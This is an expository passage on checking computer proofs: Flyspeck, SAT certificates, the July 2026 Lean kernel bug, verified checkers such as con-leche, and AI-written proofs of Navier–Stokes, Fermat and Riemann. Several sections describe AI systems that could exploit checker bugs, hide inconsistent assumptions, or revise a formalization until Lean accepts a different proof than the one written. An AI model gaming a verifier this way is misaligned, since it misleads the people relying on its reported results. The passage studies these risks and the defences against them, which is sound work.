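All of this depends on rounding in the right direction every time, because an error could make a range slightly too narrow without making it look wrong. The original code changed the processor's rounding direction at least 400 times, and each change affected every calculation after it. Hales and colleagues warned in 2009 that compilers and even processors are notorious for not following the standard for such arithmetic.

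### The Flyspeck project

Hales announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. He named the project Flyspeck by expanding the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He admits that he started it partly out of frustration, to bypass the referees.

Hales first had to rewrite the mathematics. As he filled in details, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up the space around the balls. Hales adopted it, which made the text much shorter and the computations longer. He published the result as a book in 2012. A review of the book, *Dense sphere packings* (2015), calls this a second-generation proof that is independent of the first. The Flyspeck team therefore say that they have verified the theorem but can't vouch for the original proof or its code.

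The team used two proof assistants. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had already started on the tame graphs in Isabelle, and the others worked in HOL Light, which had a good library of real analysis. The number of graphs rose because the new proof used a different definition of "tame".

| Part | Proof assistant | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | HOL Light | About 300 pages | About 5 hours |
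| Tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | A few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 programs | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | More than 23,000 pieces | About 5,000 processor-hours |

Hales estimates that Flyspeck took 20 work-years. Its proof scripts have about half a million lines, and in 2022 he counted it among the largest completed formalization projects.

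The inequalities took so long to verify because HOL Light derived the result of every addition and multiplication as a theorem instead of using the processor's built-in arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev, who formalized this part, saved time by having an ordinary program work out in advance where to split each box and how many digits to keep. HOL Light then only had to carry out the plan. A bad plan would make the proof fail, but it could not produce a false theorem.

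The team handled the linear programs in a similar way. Take the inequalities x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0. If we multiply the first by 0.704 and add it to the second, we get

1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176.

But x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, so the left side is at least 8.52. The inequalities therefore contradict each other. The multiplier 0.704 takes some work to find but only a little arithmetic to check. A list of such multipliers is a certificate, which a separate program can use to check an answer without relying on the program that found it. The team got its certificates from ordinary software that it didn't need to verify.

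The team had spread the inequalities over many parallel HOL Light sessions, and one session normally can't use a theorem from another without proving it again. To join the pieces, the team modified HOL Light to accept a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of the theorem and all the definitions and axioms behind it matched. They then combined the pieces into a single theorem, which confirmed that none was missing.

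The graphs were harder to bring into HOL Light. To list them, Isabelle had translated a verified program into a faster programming language, run it, and accepted the output as a theorem. HOL Light's kernel, its central checking program, doesn't allow this, so the team translated the statement of the Isabelle theorem into HOL Light by hand and used it there as an assumption.

The Flyspeck team announced on August 10, 2014, that they had finished. That October, a second run of the inequalities at Radboud University took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. Mark Adams, who was auditing the project, exported the main part of the proof to another checker, HOL Zero, which confirmed it. The Radboud run is good evidence against hardware faults. Adams's test is stronger for the part it covers, since a bug in HOL Light would probably not also be in HOL Zero.

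### The errors it found

The most serious error was in the text of the original proof. One step moves some of the balls' centers until a complicated region becomes a simple polygon. Hales had overlooked the possibility that a moving center might get stuck at the minimum distance of 2 from another center. The thirteen-page repair shows that this never happens. The error came to light during work on the new text, so a person writing out the argument in full, rather than a proof assistant, probably noticed it.

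The team also corrected hundreds of small errors. Some of these may have been new, since the text was changing so much.

Bauer and Nipkow's work exposed a bug in a shortcut for handling symmetry in the Java program that listed the graphs. The original run never reached the faulty lines, so its list was complete, and running the program again would not have revealed the bug. But in an early draft of the new proof, the same bug omitted two graphs.

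Fejes Tóth's 99% certainty looks reasonable in hindsight if he meant that the approach would work. It was too high if he meant that the written proof was correct, because the panel had missed a real gap. The worst known mistake was in the part that people could read, as with the four-color theorem.

### What people still had to check

People still have to check a formal proof, but Hales and colleagues explain in their 2015 account that any trained user of the two proof assistants can do most of the audit, even without being an expert on sphere packing. The auditor reruns the scripts and makes sure that nobody has added an axiom. Adams thinks auditors should assume malicious intent rather than argue that an innocent mistake would be unlikely.

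Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement is the Kepler conjecture. It refers to a packing of balls of radius 1, and states that for every such packing there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centers. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives the density, apart from balls that stick out at the edge. The density is therefore at most π/√18 plus c/r, and c/r shrinks to nothing as the container grows. To help with this check, the team proved some familiar facts about the terms in the statement, for example that their square root of x gives x when squared. Anyone who audited a formal definition of idealized reflection would have far fewer agreed facts to test it against.

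Some mathematicians worried more broadly that a formal proof might mistranslate the human one. After Gonthier finished his formal proof of the four-color theorem, the graph theorist Bojan Mohar told Science that he could not confirm that Gonthier had translated the original correctly. In most of a formal proof, a mistranslation doesn't matter, because the proof assistant either rejects the changed step or verifies that it is valid too. Mistranslation is dangerous in the final statement and in anything the proof assistant accepts without a proof.

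Flyspeck's HOL Light proof assumes a theorem, proved in Isabelle, that every tame graph is on a specified list. If someone had left out a condition when translating the definition of "tame" into HOL Light by hand, more graphs would count as tame, and the proof would rely on the unproved claim that all of them were on the list. An extra condition would be harmless, because the assumption would then claim less than Isabelle had shown. Hales calls this hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The 2015 account had also called it the greatest vulnerability, but described the translation as rote and involving no mathematical reasoning.

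Hales also dislikes how the project defined planar graphs, which are graphs that can be drawn flat without crossing edges. The Isabelle work defines them as the output of an algorithm he designed around 1993 with no thought of formal proof. He later had to prove in HOL Light that the algorithm was correct, working from his old Java program after three successive translations. He found this very unpleasant, and concludes that nobody should verify code that wasn't written with verification in mind. He also thinks that checking the inequalities wastes a great deal of computing time, and that with better methods the whole check might run on a single laptop, which would make it much easier for outsiders to repeat.

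In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison made a new translation of the graph classification into HOL Light, this time partly by machine. Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could then prove the classification in about 3,000 hours, so it would no longer have to be assumed. When Hales wrote his retrospective, someone still needed to check that the new translation agreed with his own.

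## How a small program can check a very large proof

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it. Splitting 8,633 into two factors may require trying many divisors, but one multiplication confirms that it is 89 × 97. It doesn't matter whether the factors came from a careful search, a lucky guess or a buggy program. Flyspeck relied on the same difference when ordinary software found the multipliers for its linear programs and HOL Light only did the arithmetic.

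A program that searches for a proof can therefore be long, complicated and badly written. Only the checker has to be right, and it can be much smaller.

### What passes through the kernel

Proof assistants treat whole proofs this way. Lean users seldom write out every logical step. Instead, they call tactics, which are programs that search for the steps. Nobody has to trust a tactic, because it must produce a proof in the small language of Lean's kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion.

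In the kernel's language, every expression has a type, which is the kind of thing it is. The number 3 has the type "whole number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "if p then q" works like a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. When a user applies that function to a proof of p, the kernel computes that the result has type q and compares that type with the statement the user claims to have proved. If the user claimed a different statement r, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

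The kernel also checks definitions, because a bad definition can do as much damage as a bad proof. If a system let someone define a number n as n + 1, subtracting n from both sides would give 0 = 1, a contradiction from which anyone could prove any statement.

People could even accept a verdict about values from an AI system they didn't trust, if the verdict came with a proof that the kernel accepted. But someone would first have to define idealized reflection in the kernel's language.

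### Proving that nothing works

A pair of factors is easy to check, but many results are claims that nothing of a certain kind exists, so there is no example to check. Computer scientists often write such questions as SAT (satisfiability) problems. A SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, called clauses. Each clause gives a few possibilities, at least one of which must hold. Solving the problem means finding out whether some choice of values meets every clause. If one does, the values themselves are the certificate; otherwise, the program that searched, called a SAT solver, has to supply a proof that none exists.

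A puzzle small enough to do by hand shows what such a proof looks like. The task is to color each whole number from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one color, where a and b may be equal. The numbers 1 to 4 can be colored this way, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. Adding 5 makes the task impossible, and five of the sums are enough to prove it.

| Sum | Clause that rules out all blue | Clause that rules out all red |
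|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 or 2 is red | 1 or 2 is blue |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 or 4 is red | 2 or 4 is blue |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 1, 3 or 4 is red | 1, 3 or 4 is blue |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | 1, 4 or 5 is red | 1, 4 or 5 is blue |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 2, 3 or 5 is red | 2, 3 or 5 is blue |

The certificate has only two lines. The first is "1 is blue", and the second is "contradiction".

To check the first line, a program assumes the opposite, that 1 is red, and looks for clauses with only one possibility left. Since 1 is red, 2 must be blue. Since 2 is blue, 4 must be red. Since 1 and 4 are red, 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4, and 5 must be blue because 1 + 4 = 5. That makes 2, 3 and 5 all blue, which breaks a clause in the last row. So 1 can't be red, and the program adds "1 is blue" to the list of clauses.

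For the second line, it starts with 1 as blue and repeats the same steps with the colors swapped. It finds that 2 must be red, 4 blue, and 3 and 5 red, which breaks the other clause in the last row, so no coloring is left.

The checker only fills in values that a clause forces, which is called unit propagation. If the solver had left out the first line, the checker would have rejected the certificate, because no clause forces a value at the start. No certificate of this kind could pass for the numbers 1 to 4, because they have a coloring that works, and every accepted line must hold for every such coloring.

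SAT solvers usually write their proofs in a format called DRAT, which also allows lines that rule out some solutions, provided they leave at least one if there were any. In the puzzle, swapping the two colors turns any solution into another solution. A solver could therefore declare 1 to be red and halve the search.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, solved a much larger puzzle of the same kind. The sums now involve squares, such as 3² + 4² = 5², and the question is how many numbers, counting up from 1, can be colored without any such triple having all three numbers in one color. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize for the answer. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824, but adding 7,825 makes a single-color triple unavoidable.

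A computer can check a coloring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. For 7,825 it has to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings, a number with 2,356 digits. The last step is easy to follow. In every coloring that works up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one color and 625 and 7,800 have the other. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so neither color is left for 7,825. The trouble is the phrase "in every coloring that works", which itself comes from the computation.

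The group split the problem into a million smaller ones and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores, or 35,000 hours of processor time. They had first expected to need 300,000 hours, but reduced the time by manually adjusting some constants in the formula that decides which number to color next. A badly chosen constant could only have made the search slower, whereas this sort of adjustment for speed would be worrying in a program that people have to trust.

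The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. It was still 14 terabytes after compression, so the group published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the problem. Anyone with that file can run a solver for about 13,000 hours to rebuild the proof and then check it in another 16,000. A separate proof shows that the million pieces cover every possible coloring. The only part people still have to read is the 19-line program that writes the clauses.

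The checker was an ordinary program that might have had bugs of its own. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a run with a formally verified checker. The run started from a reconstructed proof of 175 terabytes, which grew to 389 terabytes when another program spelled it out in more detail. This checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory, but it took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as the solver had taken to produce the proof.

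### The search for a plane of order ten

In a finite projective plane, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points, the same number of lines, and n + 1 points on each line, so a plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines of 11 points each. Mathematicians know of planes of every order that is a power of a prime, and they had ruled out order 6 by theory, so 10 was the first order in doubt.

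Earlier work had reduced the question to three cases. C. W. H. Lam, L. Thiel and S. Swiercz finished the hardest one in 1989, after about 27 months of computing on a VAX and three on a Cray supercomputer, and found no plane. They wrote their own search programs, which produced no certificates. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), which deals with one of the easier cases, points out that outsiders had to trust that such searches had run to the end.

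In a 2011 master's thesis, D. J. Roy repeated the search and also found no plane. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program that skips cases also finds nothing.

In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) translated the hardest case into SAT problems and also compared the intermediate counts. The search fills in a table of zeros and ones that records which points lie on which lines. It starts with a small corner, extends each possible corner to a larger block, and then tries to complete each block. Two blocks count as the same if reordering rows and columns turns one into the other. All the searches found 66 possible corners, 45 of which needed the full search. For those 45, the 1989 search counted 639,624 blocks and the new one counted 639,075.

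The totals differ by less than a tenth of a percent, partly because errors cancel. The counts disagree in eight of the 45 cases. In seven of them the 1989 count is too high, by 2,631 blocks altogether. One of those seven counts is exactly double the new one, which suggests that the old program counted every block twice. Extra blocks waste time but can't make the search miss a plane. In the eighth case, though, the old search found 5,958 blocks and the new one found 8,040, so the old search seems to have missed about a quarter of them. If one of the missing blocks had led to a plane, the 1989 search might have overlooked it.

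Nobody can find out what went wrong, because the old code and data no longer exist. Roy's total matches neither of the others. *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) also reports partial planes that earlier searches missed because of bugs, in an easier case that other researchers first settled in 1973.

The answer still stands, and the evidence for it is now much better. For each corner, a certificate proves that no blocks are missing from the list, and for each block, another certificate covers the attempts to complete it. The group used a software library to recognize blocks that differ only in the order of their rows and columns. They didn't have to trust the library, because it supplies the reordering and a checker can apply it and compare the blocks. The proofs for the final stage take up about 110 tebibytes (120 terabytes).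 Solving the problems took 15,000 hours of processor time, and checking the proofs took 33,000.

This is still not a complete formal proof. The reduction to three cases depends on a 1974 thesis that nobody had formalized, and the scripts that write the clauses are unverified. If a script omitted a legitimate arrangement from the clauses, the certificates would all pass, but the conclusion could be wrong.

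### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

A kernel is also a program, and one mistake in it can make any statement provable. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with help from AI. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

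Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in his *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain declarations of new types. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report. The layer of Lean that people normally work in would have caught the faulty declaration, so the bug mattered only if someone sent it straight to the kernel. Some users wanted to close off that route, but de Moura thinks this would be a mistake because an attacker could get around any such barrier and the kernel should not depend on anything outside it.

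Lean users already had a defense against kernel bugs. They can export a proof to a file and run it through a checker that someone else wrote, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. But an older version of nanoda accepted the disproof too. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed only a week before the report about Lean.

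People who write software separately sometimes make the same mistake, but these mistakes were different. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their bugs are unrelated. An accidental error would get past both about once in a million times. But someone who deliberately looks for a faulty proof that passes both needs only one to exist, and a powerful AI model can search extensively. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

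The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* similarly distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain ordinary mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. That seems a sensible precaution, although Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

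After the July bug, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI model that specializes in cybersecurity. They found and fixed several more programming mistakes. Nanoda had caught all of them, so a second checker was still worth having. Another checker, lean4lean, also had the July bug, because its author had copied the relevant part of the official kernel's design.

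Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean's editor putting its usual check marks next to an absurdly short “proof” of the theorem. The fault was in Lean's code for cutting up text, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The kernel's rules were correct, but the kernel runs on top of other software.

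### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner wanted a checker that could not accept a contradiction. He first tried to write one that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system, so that every run would produce its own evidence. This checker eventually handled a good part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. Proving once that a checker is correct makes that work unnecessary. Gonthier had done much the same when he proved that his program for testing configurations was correct before he ran it.

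The result was con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) calls it the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proven consistent. The AI model Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction.

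That theorem rules out programming mistakes like the one in July. For anyone who accepts the set theory, it also shows that the rules of Lean's logic don't lead to a contradiction, which testing could never establish. It does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, but declining a valid proof is an inconvenience that doesn't mislead anyone. Sutherland reports that the version bundled with Lean 4.36 declined the Riemann proof because it didn't support one kind of type, and that a newer version accepted it.

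Even with the guarantee, con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. Size may still become a problem. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using outside checkers won't scale to them.

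### What is left to trust

Verified checkers reduce how much software has to be trusted, but they don't eliminate the need for trust. The proof about con-leche covers its source code, but a computer runs the compiled version, so a bug in Lean's compiler or in the software that supports a running program could undo the guarantee. Breitner dealt with this by having an AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron and proving, with a tool called Aeneas, that con-ron follows the same algorithm. Someone who runs both checkers is safe unless two quite separate compilers, or their supporting software, fail on the same proof. That seems very unlikely to happen by accident. The July bug is a reason to be less sure that a deliberate search wouldn't find such a failure, although a compiler is much harder to attack through a proof file alone than a kernel with a missing check.

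The argument is also partly circular, because the official kernel, whose bugs prompted this work, checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. Running con-leche on its own proof would add little, since a checker that accepted everything would accept that proof too. The remaining gap is real but narrow, because a bug in the official kernel would matter here only if the proof happened to use it, and people can check the same proof with kernels written by others.

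The check also depends on the hardware and operating system. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists even cosmic rays among the things that can go wrong. Rerunning the check on other machines guards against random faults and takes much less computation than searching for the proof again.

Rechecking can't remove every assumption. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the proof about con-leche has to assume that a certain set theory is free of contradictions. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales offers mathematicians some reassurance about how this assumption relates to the set theory they know. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory and a type theory like Lean's. The set theory is ZFC, the standard axioms, plus infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes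 too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean if and only if it is provable in that set theory.

Once all the checkers have accepted a Lean theorem of this kind, anyone who still doubts it has to doubt either the machines or the axioms. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and they have studied inaccessible cardinals for nearly as long. This experience is good evidence that the axioms are consistent, but it is not a proof.

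## Checking that the right statement was proved

Someone who trusts the machines and the axioms still knows only that the formal statement is true. A person or an AI system wrote that statement, and it may differ from the theorem mathematicians had in mind. The kernel can't detect the difference, because it receives only the formal version.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a wrongly stated theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. A line of Lean code states that if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

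Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, states the theorem for positive integers, which rules out trivial solutions such as 1³ = 1³ + 0³. In his marginal note, which Bailey quotes in translation, Fermat wrote that it is impossible to separate a cube into two cubes. He didn't mention zero, but readers have always understood that it is excluded.

### When a wrong statement has a proof

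This mistake does little harm to people trying to prove the theorem, because they will fail and look for the reason. It does more harm when the task is to find out whether the statement is true. A program could disprove the statement in one line with the zeros, and someone who read only the statement's name in the code, "FermatsLastTheorem", might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

An accidental extra assumption is more dangerous, since it usually makes a statement easier to prove. Suppose a file declares that n is a natural number less than 0 and then states the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem. No such n exists, so any statement follows from the declaration, and Lean would accept a very short proof. The problem is obvious in a two-line file, but in a real project the declaration could be hundreds of lines above the theorem. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean discussion forum that inconsistent variables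 placed before a theorem could make an AI system's proof look believable, although such tricks had been rare until then.

Lean's reference manual therefore says that the ordinary check is meaningful only to someone who believes that the formal statement matches the intended one.

### How much people have to read

As with Gonthier's proof, people have to read only the statement and its definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, there is very little to read. It is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

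Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Sutherland prints in full, takes one line after the name: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Forgetting to exclude −2, −4 and so on would make the statement false. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so the statement excludes 1 to make sure that it doesn't matter what Lean returns there.

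A reader must also know what Mathlib means by the zeta function. Textbooks usually introduce it as the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. If someone had defined the function by this sum alone, it would be zero at s = 1/4, and the formal hypothesis would be false. Mathlib uses the standard extension of the function to other values of s. It also contains proofs of familiar facts about the function, such as its value of π²/6 at s = 2, which would be hard to prove if the definition were wrong.

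Other theorems need far more definitions. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and a theorem classifies each of them as a member of one of several infinite families or as one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of this theorem in 2026. By Buzzard's estimate, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, because Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups. The definitions are in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, which would take 56 hours at 100 lines an hour.

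Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is a good argument against some kinds of mistake. If a mistake had replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But a definition that is too loose would make the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, a list with the entry "any finite simple group" would make the theorem trivial.

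Unproved statements lack this evidence. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond those in Mathlib. Until someone proves the conjecture, people can only read the definitions and test them against known facts.

### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing Lean formalizations of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Buzzard. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 percent. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the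 formal statements matched the original problems.

Some of the code is easy to match to the theorem it states. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but was a great advance at the time. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to rig.

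Buzzard counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalizations were incomplete. Still, a reader who saw that a paper had Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked its main result.

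OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used the same construction. None of the three had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence for the value of formalization. All three withdrawals came from one error, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so the error would probably have been in one of those by chance alone. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers, quotes OpenAI's warning to readers that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

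### A formal proof that differs from the written one

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. OpenAI released a written proof that it can, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with a formal proof in Lean.

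The two proofs are not the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, first show with a small example how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and claims that neither factor is ever negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The correct factorization is

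(x − 1)²(x + 1),

and here neither factor is negative when x is at least −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorization without being asked to, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but Lean's verdict doesn't make the written proof right.

An AI system that formalizes a proof typically revises its code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop checks whether the code still follows the written argument. If that argument contains a mistake, a faithful translation will never pass, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

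The differences in the Navier–Stokes case are more technical. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation whose right-hand side is a given function. It bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of that function, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The proof writes the function as a sum of waves, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid, with faster waves farther from the center. Apart from constant factors, the steps for a wave at a large distance r are as follows:

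- Because m + 4 derivatives are bounded, the wave has size at most 1/rᵐ⁺⁴.
- Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies this by at most rᵐ, and solving the equation multiplies it by at most r, which leaves 1/r³.
- The number of grid points near distance r grows in proportion to r, so all the waves together add up to something like the sum of 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean proof makes the waves shrink like 1/r⁴, which requires a fifth extra derivative, although 1/r³ would have been enough. The paper's lemma therefore implies the Lean version, but not vice versa. A second mismatch, in a bound on the effect of pressure, is larger. The Lean proof replaces a theorem that the paper cites with an easier fact and arrives at a different bound.

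Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also have little doubt that the result is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They add that many of the October papers differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways. People can still make a mistake at the last link, when they interpret the output. Lean checked the theorem, but anyone who wants to use the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives still has to check that lemma in the ordinary way.

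Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, since someone would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for all programs. For instance, the phrase "let n be the number of steps this program takes" names a number only if the program stops. Their result means that no automatic method will work for every possible text, but few papers depend on such phrases, so comparing a particular paper with its Lean code may still be possible.

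The Navier–Stokes proof also answered a different question from the one most experts had in mind, which was about a fluid with no external force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the official prize problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, includes an option in which an external force such as gravity acts on the fluid. OpenAI's solution uses a force contrived to make the flow blow up, and three mathematicians soon proved that the method can't work without a force. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists a readable but still incomplete proof for the unforced case, announced on November 20.

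A formal statement could match Fefferman's text word for word and still have this gap, because the gap is between the text and the question it was meant to express. Experts had 26 years to study the official wording before a proof relied on the gap. A new specification of idealized reflection would not have had that scrutiny.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post proposes four questions about any collection of Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

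1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The second question, which sounds trivial, gave Buzzard trouble in September 2026, when Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the formal proof in 11 days with limited human guidance. It has about 100,000 lines of code for each page of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, partly because Wiles could cite many earlier results. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, in case it did something harmful, such as deleting his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent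 him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

Buzzard's *FLT* (2026) notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last of the 100 theorems on Freek Wiedijk's list to be formalized. The code follows a 1995 account of the original argument, whereas Buzzard had been formalizing a more modern proof. Mathematicians had found an error in Wiles's first version, from 1993, but by 2026 nobody seriously doubted the repaired proof, so the Lean check added little confidence in the theorem. A successful check mattered much more for the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis, which had no accepted proof.

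The third question is necessary because the theorem on the screen may not be the one that Lean proved. The code could define its own "RiemannHypothesis" or change the meaning of a symbol. Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called Comparator for high-stakes cases. A person writes a short "challenge" file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data, runs it through the kernel and checks that it proves the statement in the challenge. According to Lean's instructions for the tool, the person also lists the axioms that the proof may use. Without this list, someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and prove it in one step.

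### The Riemann proof, checked within a day

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his proof on November 20, eight days after Buzzard's post. He published only Lean code, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that all four questions had satisfactory answers.

The first answer was almost immediate, since the theorem uses Mathlib's existing statement. Experts in Lean and in number theory had already examined it.

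For the second, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules (Lean's term for files) without an error. He also confirmed that his copies of 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored copy of Mathlib with a different zeta function. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

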